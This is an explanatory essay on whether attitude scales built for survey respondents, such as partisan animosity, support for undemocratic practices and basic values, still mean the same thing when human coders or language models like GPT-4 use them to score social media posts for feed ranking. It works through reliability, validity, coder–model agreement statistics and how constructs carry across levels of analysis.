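# Scoring posts and AI outputs with attitude scales made for people

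## What does an attitude scale measure, and what changes when it is applied to a post?

An attitude scale is a set of survey questions that researchers use to measure something they cannot observe directly, such as how much a person distrusts other people or dislikes the supporters of a rival political party. Psychologists and political scientists have built such scales for decades and test them on people. More recently, researchers have rewritten the definitions behind the questions as instructions for a human coder or a large language model, which then gives a number to a single social media post. A ranking algorithm can use that number to move the post up or down a feed. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, did this with eight attitudes related to democracy and the opposing party in the United States. The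 post's number has the same name as the attitude in the survey, but whether it measures the same thing depends on how a scale works when a person fills it in.

### How answers become a score

A scale's construct is the characteristic its designers want to measure. One of the eight constructs is support for undemocratic practices. To measure it, Jia and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with four statements about their own party: that it should reduce the number of polling stations in areas that support the other party, that its governors should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party appointed, that its governors should prosecute journalists who accuse its politicians of misconduct without revealing sources, and that it should not accept the results of elections it loses.

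Suppose one respondent answers four statements with 10, 5, 15 and 10, and another answers with 70, 60, 80 and 70. Their average scores are 10 and 70. A researcher who reads those scores as a difference in attitude assumes that the difference in attitude caused the difference in answers. Accidents also change answers. If the first respondent misreads the last statement and answers 50 instead of 10, a survey with only that statement would be wrong by 40 points, while the average of four rises from 10 to 20. This is the main reason for asking several questions about one construct.

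Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between respondents and not from accidents of this kind. Researchers often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of questions and with how closely the answers go together. For k questions with similar spread and an average correlation of r between them,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Jia and colleagues report an alpha of .76 for the four statements. That implies an average correlation of about .44 between them, so a single statement would have a reliability of only about .44. But alpha doesn't show what the answers have in common, and it can be high even when everyone misunderstands the statements in the same way.

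### Why validity belongs to a use

The answers all concern validity. The standard reference is *Validity* (2014), the first chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) issue together. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, each association's governing body has approved the volume as best practice for its members. The associations define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and they consider the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

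Their example of a kindergarten test shows why. A school district tests children for readiness and keeps the low scorers out. The scores may predict very well who will cope with kindergarten tasks. But if the district claims that the policy does children the most good, it needs other evidence, even though the test and the children are the same. The low scorers might be the ones who would gain most from attending.

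A score can go wrong in two ways. It can miss part of the construct, as when an anxiety test covers only physical symptoms. *Validity* calls this construct underrepresentation. Something outside the construct can also raise or lower the score, which is construct-irrelevant variance. The population matters as well as the purpose, because a mathematics test that depends on good reading has this second fault for pupils who are still learning English but perhaps not for their classmates.

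The standard survey question on trust asks whether most people can be trusted. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) uses World Values Survey data from 51 countries to estimate whom respondents have in mind. In 41 of the countries, "most people" referred mainly to people outside the respondent's own groups, as researchers intend. Respondents had a much narrower range of people in mind in Confucian countries and a wider range in rich ones. Adjusting for these differences substantially changed some countries' places in the trust rankings.

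The same thing happens within one country. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, put the question to 1,500 people in the United States and then asked who had come to mind. About 31 percent had been thinking of people they knew, so for them a question about trust in people in general measured trust in friends, relatives or colleagues. Their answers were also more trusting, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. When the question specified a total stranger, the share thinking of people they knew fell to 13 percent. A text classifier sorted most of the open answers and in testing missed about three in ten of those that mentioned known people, so the real shares may be somewhat higher.

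Questions about political violence have a different weakness. They can overstate support when people answer at random or misread the question. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* summarises four studies in which politically disengaged respondents reported more support for violence than others did. Earlier surveys had offered them no "I don't know" option, and researchers counted four of the five available answers as acceptance. Someone who answers at random on such a scale therefore has an 80 percent chance of being counted as accepting violence. If a tenth of a sample answers that way and nobody supports violence, the survey result will still be about 8 percent support. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes follow-up interviews, run by an AI system, in which most "yes" answers were found to come from misunderstanding the question.

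Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that validity is a property of the test itself, not of how its scores are interpreted. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. This is stricter in one respect, because it is not enough for scores to correlate with the right things. The trust findings are a problem on either account, because in the associations' terms the interpretation fails for some respondents, and in Borsboom's terms a different attribute is causing those respondents' answers.

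*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by the same three authors, also points out that most measurement models describe differences between people. Such a model can be right about why one respondent scores 70 and another 10 without describing what happens inside either of them, or what would make one person's score change. Researchers have to model the process within the person to explain that. The distinction concerns the unit of analysis, meaning the kind of thing that a score or a correlation describes. The unit can be a person, a population, a post, the author of a post, a reader or a whole feed, and applying evidence about one unit to another requires an argument.

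### The eight attitudes

The attitudes that Jia and colleagues used come from *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024), a survey experiment with 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. The table below gives means, with standard deviations in brackets, for participants who saw no treatment. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a high score always means more of the attitude in the first column, so answers that express warmth, trust or comfort are reverse-scored.

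| Attitude | Definition | One survey question (party names replaced, some wording shortened) | Mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike for supporters of the other party | How would you rate the other party's supporters, from very cold to very warm? | 68.1 (20.5) |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Support for own-party actions that violate electoral fairness, checks and balances or civil liberties | Agree or disagree: my party should not accept the results of elections if they lose. | 26.5 (23.2) |
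| Support for partisan violence | Support for own-party members who use violence against the other side | How justified is it for your party to use violence if the other party wins more races in the next election? | 10.8 (20.3) |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to vote for own-party candidates who have violated democratic principles | How would you vote if your party's candidate said the party should not accept elections it loses? | 52.5 (23.6) |
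| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to the two parties working together | How much would you like to see Democratic and Republican representatives work together? | 20.9 (21.7) |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can most people be trusted, or do you need to be very careful? | 53.5 (27.7) |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with supporters of the other party | How comfortable are you having close friends from the other party? | 30.7 (27.1) |
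| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Skepticism about facts that favour the other party's worldview | For Republicans: how likely is it that Joe Biden was lawfully elected in 2020? | 51.6 (21.5) |

Voelkel and colleagues call only some of these attitudes antidemocratic. They define antidemocratic attitudes as support for actions that undermine democratic principles or involve political violence, which covers the attitudes to undemocratic practices, violence and undemocratic candidates. They explicitly exclude opposition to cooperation and biased evaluation of facts. Jia and colleagues apply the label "anti-democratic attitudes" to all eight, although a person who scores high only on social distrust has not expressed opposition to democracy. Later work on posts uses the name AAPA, for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity.

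The random-answer problem also applies here, though in a different form. These scales run from 0 to 100, so random answers average 50. Careless respondents therefore barely change the mean for social distrust, which is 53.5, but they could considerably raise the mean for partisan violence, which is 10.8.

### Reading the numbers: the feeling thermometer and Cohen's d

The first question in the table is a feeling thermometer, a rating of how warmly a person feels towards a group. A rating of 50 is neutral, higher ratings are favourable, and lower ones are unfavourable. Researchers measure animosity towards the other party by subtracting its rating from 100, so a rating of 30 becomes an animosity of 70. Political scientists have tracked partisan feeling this way since the 1970s. Voelkel and colleagues note that average animosity among American partisans rose by 21.9 points between 1978 and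 2016, or about 0.6 points a year, which gives a rough sense of how large a shift of a few points is.

They also gave each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party, and averaged the result with the thermometer rating. Jia and colleagues used the thermometer rating alone, so "partisan animosity" is not quite the same quantity in the two studies.

Experimenters often report the difference between two groups as Cohen's d, the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues found that animosity was 4.97 points lower among people whose feed put high-scoring posts at the bottom than among people whose feed put the most popular posts first. They report this as a d of .25, so the standard deviation must be about 20 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of .25 means that about 60 percent of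 the first group fall below the average of the second. By convention, .2 is a small effect and .5 a medium one.

The same shift in points gives a different d on different scales because d depends on how much people's scores vary. With the standard deviations in the table, a 5.5-point drop is a d of .27 for partisan violence and .20 for social distrust.

### What a post's score could mean

A post does not answer survey questions, have friends in the other party, or vote. It also has no attitude, so variation in an attitude of its own cannot produce its score. Several of the eight attitudes are hard to state for a post because the meaning of the survey wording depends on who is answering. "The other party" means Republicans when a Democrat takes the survey and Democrats when a Republican does. A coder who rates a post has to decide whether the phrase refers to the party opposing the author's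 or the reader's.

The number a post receives, its content score, can stand for the attitude the text expresses, the subject it depicts, or the change it causes in readers. Jia and colleagues use more than one of these meanings. In their coding instructions, a rating records how strongly an attitude is present in a post, which could refer to either the attitude expressed or the subject depicted. Elsewhere they describe the score as the extent to which the post "promotes" the attitude, and in another place as the post's "impact", a term that can only refer to an effect on readers.

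An invented post shows how much the readings differ. A local newspaper writes, "Two men set fire to a party's county office last night. Leaders of both parties called the attack indefensible." A coder has to rate the post for support for partisan violence on the scale Jia and colleagues used, which runs from 1 (no sign of the attitude) to 3 (a strong presence).

The post gets a 1 if it is scored by the attitude it voices, because the only opinion in it is a condemnation. The lowest score on the scale means that the attitude is absent, so the scale can't distinguish this post from one about gardening, which also gets a 1. A person answering the survey can express opposition by choosing "strongly disagree".

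If the post is scored by its subject, it gets a 3, because it is entirely about partisan violence. A coder or a language model that reacts to words like "fire" and "attack" will tend to give that score even when the instructions ask about the attitude the post expresses. *Validity* describes a close parallel, in which judges marking an essay for its content are swayed by the handwriting. Agreement between coders does not rule the problem out, because two coders can be swayed in the same way.

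A post's effect depends on the reader as well as the text. One reader may see leaders of both parties reject the attack and become less tolerant of violence. Another, who belongs to the party whose office burned, may come to dislike the other party more without changing their support for violence. A third may conclude that such attacks are now normal. An effect can therefore be stated only for a given reader or as an average over a given group of readers. The eight attitudes can also move in different directions. One video in the megastudy, which warned about the collapse of democracy, lowered support for undemocratic practices but raised support for partisan violence.

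Each reading of a score needs its own evidence. If the score is read as the attitude a post voices, researchers can check it against the judgement of careful readers who know the political context. This reading can also meet Borsboom and colleagues' condition, because texts differ in the stance they take and that difference can cause a coder to give different scores. The attribute would then be a property of texts, so the survey evidence on the eight attitudes would be of little use in judging how well the scores measure it. If the score is read as the subject a post depicts, checking the topic is enough. If it is read as an effect on readers, researchers need an experiment in which some people see the post, others do not, and both groups then answer survey questions. Such an experiment uses the original scale as researchers intended, with people answering for themselves.

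## How was a scale of anti-democratic attitudes turned into a score for posts?

Ranking algorithms mostly sort posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, like or comment. Users constantly produce engagement data but no comparable data on distrust or partisan animosity, and no survey could cover every post. Jia and colleagues address this lack of data with what they call a societal objective function. They start from a construct that social scientists have already defined and write a codebook, a set of rules people can use to rate posts for that construct. They then put the same rules into prompts for a language model, which can score any number of posts. A ranking algorithm can use these scores instead of predicted engagement or alongside it.

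### The posts, the coders and the rules

Jia and colleagues collected 10,000 posts from January 2023 using CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that let outsiders follow public Facebook posts. They chose the most popular posts on political pages, such as those of parties, candidates and government bodies. They then selected 405 of these, ranging from 24 to 92,520 likes, comments, shares and other reactions per post.

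Two members of the research team rated every post from 1 to 3 on each of the eight attitudes and added up the ratings, so each post's total is between 8 and 24. Jia and colleagues call this total the democratic attitude score, although a high score means more of the *anti*-democratic attitudes. Adding the ratings gives each attitude the same weight, so a strong sign of support for violence counts the same as a strong sign of distrust of people in general.

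The coders took the definitions of the eight attitudes from the earlier survey research and worked out for themselves what to look for in a post. The cue "emotion or exaggeration" emerged only while they were developing the scheme, and it became part of all eight rules. None of the survey questions is about how emotionally a person talks about politics.

The table gives the rules from Jia and colleagues' prompts, shortened and partly reworded, and the ratings two invented posts would get under them. The insulting post reads: "The other party is a pack of lying crooks, the worst people EVER to hold office. I am sick of every single one of them!" The court post reads: "The governor should ignore yesterday's court ruling. The other party appointed the judge." A post with none of the cues gets a 1. An asterisk marks a case the rules don't cover.

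| Attitude | Cues | Rating of 2 | Rating of 3 | Insulting post | Court post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | A: partisan name-calling; B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | A and B | 3 | 1 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | A: support for such practices; B1: partisan name-calling; B2: emotion or exaggeration | B1 or B2, without A | A, B1 and B2 | 2 | 1 to 3* |
| Support for partisan violence | A: support for such violence; B1: partisan name-calling; B2: emotion or exaggeration | B1 or B2, without A | A, B1 and B2 | 2 | 1 |
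| Support for undemocratic candidates | A: support for such candidates; B1: partisan name-calling; B2: emotion or exaggeration | A, but not B1 or B2 | A, B1 and B2 | 1* | 1 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | A: name-calling or terms that reduce trust; B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | A and B | 3 | 1 |
| Social distrust | A: name-calling or terms that reduce trust; B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | A and B | 3 | 1 |
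| Social distance | A: hostile or prejudiced wording, or wording that makes people feel distrustful, distant or insecure; B1: emotion or exaggeration; B2: an event that harms a community or erodes trust, such as a mass shooting | A, but not B1 or B2 | A, B1 and B2 | 2* | 1 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | A: political facts presented partially, or a political stance on a controversial issue; B: emotion or exaggeration | A or B | A and B | 2 | 2 |
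| **Total** | | | | **18** | **9 to 11** |

### What the rules do to the two posts

The insulting post gets a 3 for partisan animosity because it contains name-calling and exaggeration. It supports neither undemocratic practices nor violence, but it gets a 2 for each because name-calling or emotion is enough for that score. The same two cues give it a 3 for opposition to cooperation and a 3 for social distrust. Its 2 for biased evaluation of facts comes from the emotion alone, since the post takes no position on any issue.

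The other two ratings need some guesswork. For undemocratic candidates, the rules cover a post with no cues, a post that calmly supports such a candidate, and a post with all three cues. An insult that endorses nobody fits none of these, but a 1 seems sensible. For social distance, the post has hostile terms and emotion but doesn't mention a damaging event, so it falls short of a 3. The rule for a 2 appears to exclude posts with emotion, but a 2 is still the nearest fit. With these choices, the total is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 18 out of 24. A coder who rated both doubtful cases one point higher would get 20.

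The court post nearly repeats one of the four survey statements on undemocratic practices, that governors should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party appointed. Agreeing strongly with that statement would raise a person's survey score. But the rules have no rating for a post that supports an undemocratic practice without name-calling or emotion. Even if a coder gives the court post a 3, its total is only 11. An algorithm that moves posts with high totals down the feed would leave it well above the insulting post, although only the court post supports an action that Voelkel and colleagues would call antidemocratic. The rules also have no rating for a post that argues calmly for partisan violence.

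The rules also don't limit "emotion" to anger. Applied literally, they give a joyful post about a bill that both parties passed ("Best day EVER!") a 2 on six of the attitudes and a total of 14. The coders presumably didn't score posts this way, but in that case their ratings depended on something that isn't in the rules.

### How far the cues are from the survey questions

Some cues match the survey question behind them much more closely than others. The match is fairly close for partisan animosity. The survey asks how warmly or coldly a person feels towards the other party's supporters, and people who call those supporters names probably feel cold towards them. But someone can also detest the other party and write about it politely.

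The survey question and the coding rule differ much more for social distrust. The survey asks whether most people can be trusted, while an emotional insult aimed at a single party scores a 3 under the coding rule. Someone who thinks one party is full of crooks may still trust most people.

Opposition to cooperation has the same cues and rule as social distrust, word for word, and none of the cues mentions cooperation. "I will vote against every bill the other party proposes" contains no name-calling or exaggeration, so on a strict reading it gets a 1. But the definition at the top of the prompt describes the attitude as resistance to working across parties, so a rater could follow the definition over the cues. Something like this seems to have happened, because GPT-4, the model Jia and colleagues used, matched the coders on 89 percent of posts for opposition to cooperation but only 79 percent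 for distrust. The two figures would be the same if the coders and the model had both relied on the cues alone.

The survey measures biased evaluation of facts by asking whether people accept specific facts that are awkward for their own side. A political stance on a controversial issue is enough to give a post a 2, even if all its facts are correct.

All eight rules include emotional language, six include name-calling, and a seventh includes hostile terms. One angry sentence can therefore raise most of a post's ratings at once, which matters if the eight scores are read as separate measurements.

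### From codebook to prompt

Jia and colleagues wrote one prompt for each attitude. Each prompt contains the attitude's name, a short definition, a list of cues, the rules for rating a post 1, 2 or 3, and an instruction to give a rating followed by a reason. The prompts for undemocratic practices and candidates also include examples close to the survey statements, such as closing polling stations in the opponents' areas or attacking the independence of the courts. GPT-4 received no sample posts with correct ratings. The team used 205 of the 405 posts to improve the wording and ran the final test on the other 200, which the prompts had not been fitted to.

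They measured agreement mainly with Krippendorff's alpha, which is a different statistic from the Cronbach's alpha used for survey questions. It compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would predict. The figures for the two coders cover all 405 posts, and those for the models cover the 200 test posts.

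| Attitude | Two coders (α) | GPT-4 and coders (α) | GPT-3.5 and coders (α) | Exact matches, GPT-4 and coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | .889 | .806 | .694 | 90.5% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | .798 | −.093 | −.003 | 72.5% |
| Support for partisan violence | .697 | .730 | .356 | 90.0% |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | .798 | .321 | .039 | 97.5% |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | .810 | .689 | .621 | 89.0% |
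| Social distrust | .775 | .608 | .628 | 79.0% |
| Social distance | .807 | .685 | .637 | 77.5% |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | .756 | .507 | .737 | 56.0% |
| Total score | .895 | .778 | .761 | |

GPT-4 also ranked the posts much as the coders did. Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was .75 for the total score. GPT-4's total differed from the coders' by about 1.2 points on average. For single attitudes, the median alpha was .647.

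The undemocratic candidates row shows why the percentage of matches can mislead. GPT-4 matched the coders on 97.5 percent of posts, but alpha is only .321. The coders gave 99 percent of the test posts a 1 for this attitude, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched them more often than GPT-4 did.

The result for undemocratic practices is worse. The coders again gave 99 percent of posts a 1, which leaves about two posts in 200 with a higher rating. GPT-4 disagreed with them on 55 posts, so it must have given a 2 or a 3 to more than 50 posts in which the coders saw no sign of the attitude. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the attitude's rarity, which made the prompt hard to calibrate, and they point out that an attitude that almost always gets a 1 hardly affects the coders' totals.

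Another possible explanation is that the coders were stricter about undemocratic practices than the printed rule, under which any post with name-calling or emotional language should get at least a 2. If they had followed that rule, only about two of the 200 test posts could have had either cue. The rule for violence uses the same two cues, so hardly any post could have got more than a 1 for violence. But an alpha of .730 for violence, with 20 mismatches, is possible only if the coders rated a good many posts above 1. So they can't have applied both rules as printed. They probably looked for actual support for undemocratic practices, while GPT-4 followed the prompt. In that case they would have given the insulting post a 1 on this attitude and a total of 17.

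The older GPT-3.5 agreed with the coders on the total almost exactly as well as GPT-4 did, but the two models differed widely in how well they agreed with the coders on single attitudes. Alpha for violence was .730 with GPT-4 and .356 with GPT-3.5, while alpha for biased evaluation of facts was .507 with GPT-4 and .737 with GPT-3.5. Good agreement on the total is therefore weak evidence that a model has rated any particular attitude well.

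The coders' alpha of .895 shows that two people who had written the rules together applied them in much the same way, but not that the rules identify the right posts. A model given the same codebook will repeat any mistake the coders share. To check the rules, Jia and colleagues would have needed readers who hadn't seen the cues to judge the posts from the definitions alone. They instead tested the score in experiments with reranked feeds, which can show that the ranking changes how people feel but not that an individual rating, such as a 2 for violence, was correct.

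### The later version: eight yes-or-no questions

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the eight attitudes to posts on X, formerly Twitter, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The scoring procedure had to work within seconds because a browser extension was rearranging participants' feeds as they loaded.

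A small language model first selects the political posts, broadly defined to include news and social issues. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answers eight questions about the text of each one. The question for partisan animosity is "Do the following messages express partisan animosity?", followed by the definition "dislike for opposing partisans". Each yes adds a point, so the score runs from 0 to 8, and a post with four or more points counts as AAPA. A little under a third of the political posts in participants' feeds reached that level before the experiment changed the feeds. If the model took longer than eight seconds to answer, the system recorded the attitude as absent, so delays could only lower a post's score.

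The new prompts drop the 1-to-3 scale, along with the rules that left gaps and the phrase "emotion or exaggeration". The court post can now clearly get a point for supporting an undemocratic practice, whatever its tone. It would probably get one or two points in total and fall short of the cut-off. The insulting post could plausibly get a yes for animosity, social distance, social distrust and opposition to cooperation, which would make it AAPA.

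With a cut-off of four, very different posts count as equivalent. Of the 256 possible patterns of eight answers, 163 contain at least four yeses. Six of those include none of the three attitudes that Voelkel and colleagues call antidemocratic. Such patterns may well be common, because the attitudes that GPT-3.5 found most often were social distance, biased evaluation of facts and partisan animosity. A post with those three needs only one more yes, for distrust or opposition to cooperation, to fit one of the six patterns. The prompts for social distance and biased evaluation of facts are also the two that kept broad cues from the older codebook. For example, a message can still count as biased evaluation because it discusses "a controversial issue with a certain political stance".

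The verb also changed, from Jia and colleagues' "promotes" to "express". "Promotes" could mean that a post argues for the attitudes or that it spreads them among readers, while "express" refers only to the text. The effect on readers then becomes a separate hypothesis, which Piccardi and colleagues test in an experiment on whether seeing more or fewer AAPA posts changes people's feelings towards the other party. One prompt still mixes content with effect, since it describes messages that "increase social distance".

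Piccardi and colleagues rely on the earlier study for the accuracy of the labels, and write that the classifier agrees with trained annotators as well as they agree with each other. The earlier figures don't support this. GPT-4's alpha with the coders was .778 for the total, against .895 between the coders, and it was lower than theirs for seven of the eight attitudes. GPT-3.5's was lower for all eight. Those figures also come from Facebook posts rated from 1 to 3 under the cue rules. They are weak evidence for the accuracy of yes-or-no answers to shorter prompts on X posts, and no evidence that four is the right cut-off.

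### Labelling posts with basic values

Several of the same researchers have applied the approach to basic values, a much broader construct. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, basic values are general goals, such as caring, achievement, tradition and personal security, that guide a person's choices across situations. The current version of the theory has 19 values, and psychologists use a 57-question survey to measure how much each one matters to a person. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate X posts from 0 to 6 on each value, so that users could ask for more of some values in their feeds and less of others.

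Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of ordinary people, which Jia and colleagues had not done. The human ratings came from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), a study that paid 1,079 Americans to rate 30 posts each from a pool of 5,211, after a short training and a test. On about 4,500 of these posts, GPT-4o's ratings were on average 0.95 points away from the average human rating, while a single rater was 1.07 points away from the average of the others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with the consensus better than an individual does. That is true, but the test is fairly easy, because individual ratings scatter widely around an average and cautious, middling ratings tend to land closer to it.

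Epstein and colleagues compared the model with individual people and got a less favorable result. For each post, they ranked the 19 values by how strongly each rater saw them, then correlated the raters' rankings. Two people's rankings correlated at .201 on average, and a person's and GPT-4o's at .165. The model worked from instructions alone in this test, whereas Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had also given it two worked examples. These correlations exaggerate the disagreement. If one rater sees only caring in a post and another sees only tolerance, the correlation is about −.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend using the numbers only for comparison.

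Even so, the two coders' agreement of .895 is much higher than that of Epstein and colleagues' raters. The statistics and constructs differ, but the way the raters worked probably matters more. Jia and colleagues' coders had built a list of visible cues together, while Epstein and colleagues' raters were strangers who each had to decide whether a post reflects humility. A list of cues makes agreement easier, but it may replace the construct with something simpler.

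How much agreement researchers find also depends on what they count as agreement. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had two people read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and choose the most prominent of ten Schwartz values. The two chose the same value for 62.4 percent of the texts. Two models had already agreed on a label for every text. At least one of the two people chose that label for 95 percent of the texts, but both chose it for only 61 percent. A report could cite either figure as human support for the labels.

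Researchers also disagree about what it means to express a value. Under Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' rules, a post that contradicts a value gets a 0, the same as an unrelated post. Under an annotation guide in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), "even if a sentence violates the value, it still expresses it," and annotators record separately whether the sentence supports or violates the value. A post that mocks people for obeying the law would therefore get a 0 for rule conformity under Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' rules but could rank high for it under the guide, so combining the two sets of labels would mix different measurements.

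Some of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, Epstein and colleagues could partly predict whether people would see the value in a post from how strongly they held it themselves. They therefore stopped using a single correct label. Each participant answered 25 questions about a shared set of posts, and a model used the answers to adjust its ratings to that person. Its correlation with individual raters rose to .334, compared with .294 for an unadjusted model trained on the average ratings. The adjusted score predicts what one reader will see in a post, so the same post can have a different score for each reader.

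## Are the eight attitudes related in posts as they are in people?

The survey and the post scores use the same names for the eight attitudes. One way to check whether the names mean the same thing in both is to see whether the same attitudes go together. Suppose people who dislike the other party are only slightly more likely than others to support violence, but posts that show one of these attitudes usually show the other. Survey findings about how the two attitudes are related would then be a poor guide to posts.

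### What a shared name requires

Organisational psychologists have faced a similar problem for decades, because they use the same words for employees, teams and whole companies. Kozlowski and Klein (2000) distinguish two ways that members' characteristics can produce a characteristic of their group. In composition, the group's characteristic is essentially the same as the members'. For example, a company has a climate for service when its employees share the perception that it rewards good customer service. The employees' perception and the company's climate have the same content, meaning and relations to other constructs, which is called cross-level isomorphism. In compilation, the characteristics at the two levels share only a subject area. A team's performance may combine one member's excellence at one task with another's at a different task, so what makes an individual perform well need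 not make a team perform well.

*Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels* (Chan, 1998) describes five composition models and the evidence each one needs. The table applies them to an invented case in which researchers survey the residents of many towns about distrust to describe the towns themselves.

| Model | What describes the town | Evidence needed |
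|---|---|---|
| Additive | The residents' average distrust, however much they differ | The average predicts what a town's distrust should predict |
| Direct consensus | The same average, but only where residents largely agree | High agreement within towns, and an average that predicts what it should |
| Referent-shift consensus | The average answer to a new question, about how distrustful other people in the town are | High agreement on the new question, and an average that predicts what it should |
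| Dispersion | How much residents differ in their distrust | No separate camps within the town, and a measure of spread that predicts what it should |
| Process | A change in the town, such as growing distrust, that parallels a change within a person | A counterpart at each level for every important part of the process |

None of the five covers the step from a person to a post, because they describe groups built from their members and a post isn't made of people. (A feed is made of posts, so averaging the scores in a feed does follow the additive model.) But the referent-shift model is relevant because it warns that changing whom a statement is about can change the answers. Chan's example is the difference between "I am confident that I can perform this task" and the same statement about "my team". Someone can agree strongly with one and reject the other, so the average answer to the personal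 statement may not reflect the members' confidence in their team. Rewording "I distrust most people" as "this post expresses distrust of most people" also changes what the statement is about, from the respondent to the post, and who answers it, from the respondent to a coder or a language model.

Even comparing two groups of people on the same survey requires an assumption. In the usual model, a person's answer to question j is

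answer = τⱼ + λⱼ · attitude + error.

Here τⱼ is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero, and λⱼ is how many points that answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. Measurement invariance means that τⱼ and λⱼ are the same in both groups, so two people with the same attitude give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to.

Chan describes two ways this can fail. In a "beta change", the groups use the answer scale differently, so a 70 from one group reflects a stronger attitude than a 70 from the other. In a "gamma change", the question means something different to each group. For example, a question about the climate at work might measure concern for safety in one group and respect for authority in another. The narrower idea of "most people" that Delhey, Newton and Welzel found in Confucian countries is close to a gamma change.

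Testing for invariance requires both groups to answer the same questions, so researchers can do it between Democrats and Republicans but not between people and posts. They can still compare how the eight scores relate to one another in posts and in people. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the post scores are wrong, because a doctor can measure height and weight equally well in children and adults, and the two may still correlate more strongly in children. But a mismatch would mean that the attitudes fail Kozlowski and Klein's condition of having the same relations to other constructs.

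### Reliability depends on what researchers compare

A scale also doesn't take its reliability along when it moves to a new kind of object. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed, makes this explicit by asking which objects a score is supposed to tell apart. In its simplest form,

reliability = variance between objects / (variance between objects + error variance).

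If the objects being scored, such as people, posts or feeds, hardly differ from one another, even a small error makes the scores unreliable.

The survey by Jia and colleagues shows the effect among people. Scores for support for undemocratic practices had a standard deviation of 18.5, a variance of about 343. With a reliability of .76, about 260 of that variance comes from stable differences between people and 82 from error. Republicans' scores varied more than Democrats', with standard deviations of 21.0 and 16.1. If the error variance was 82 in both parties, the reliability was about .81 among Republicans and .68 among Democrats. The statements were equivalent, so on that assumption the reliability was lower among Democrats because they differed less from one another.

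Posts can differ far less than that. Since the coders gave 99 percent of the test posts a 1 for this attitude, the variance between posts would be only about .04 even if all the others got a 3. A rater who mistakenly adds a point to 2 percent of posts has an error variance of about .02, so the reliability would be .04 / .06, or .67. The same rater's reliability would be .98 for an attitude that 30 percent of posts show strongly and the rest don't show at all. If the coders were right, GPT-4's 55 mismatches in 200 posts imply an error variance of at least about .2 and a reliability of at best about .17.

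Chan argues that if a company's departments don't differ in their average climate scores, researchers have reason to doubt that departmental climate is a useful construct. Similarly, popular posts from political pages hardly differ in their support for undemocratic practices, although people clearly do.

### Which attitudes move together in people

Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 treatments on eight attitudes, which gave them 200 effects. For each pair of attitudes, they correlated the effects across the treatments. A high correlation means that treatments with a large effect on one attitude also tended to have a large effect on the other. The researchers reason that attitudes that respond similarly to many different treatments are probably causally linked or overlap in meaning.

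The table shows the correlations for four of the attitudes. The last column gives the groups of attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues found occurring together in posts.

| Attitude | With animosity | With undemocratic practices | With violence | With undemocratic candidates | Group in posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | – | .25 | −.02 | .56 | Animosity |
| Social distrust | .73 | .31 | −.24 | .57 | Animosity |
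| Social distance | .71 | .40 | .13 | .49 | Animosity |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | .45 | .34 | −.13 | .54 | Animosity |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | .60 | .50 | .16 | .61 | On its own |
| Support for undemocratic practices | .25 | – | .27 | .75 | Practices |
| Support for partisan violence | −.02 | .27 | – | −.04 | Practices |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | .56 | .75 | −.04 | – | Practices |

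Voelkel and colleagues measured animosity with a thermometer rating and a money-sharing task, and effects on the two correlated at .83. The correlation of .75 between undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates is nearly as high as this correlation between two measures of one attitude. The correlation between animosity and violence is practically zero.

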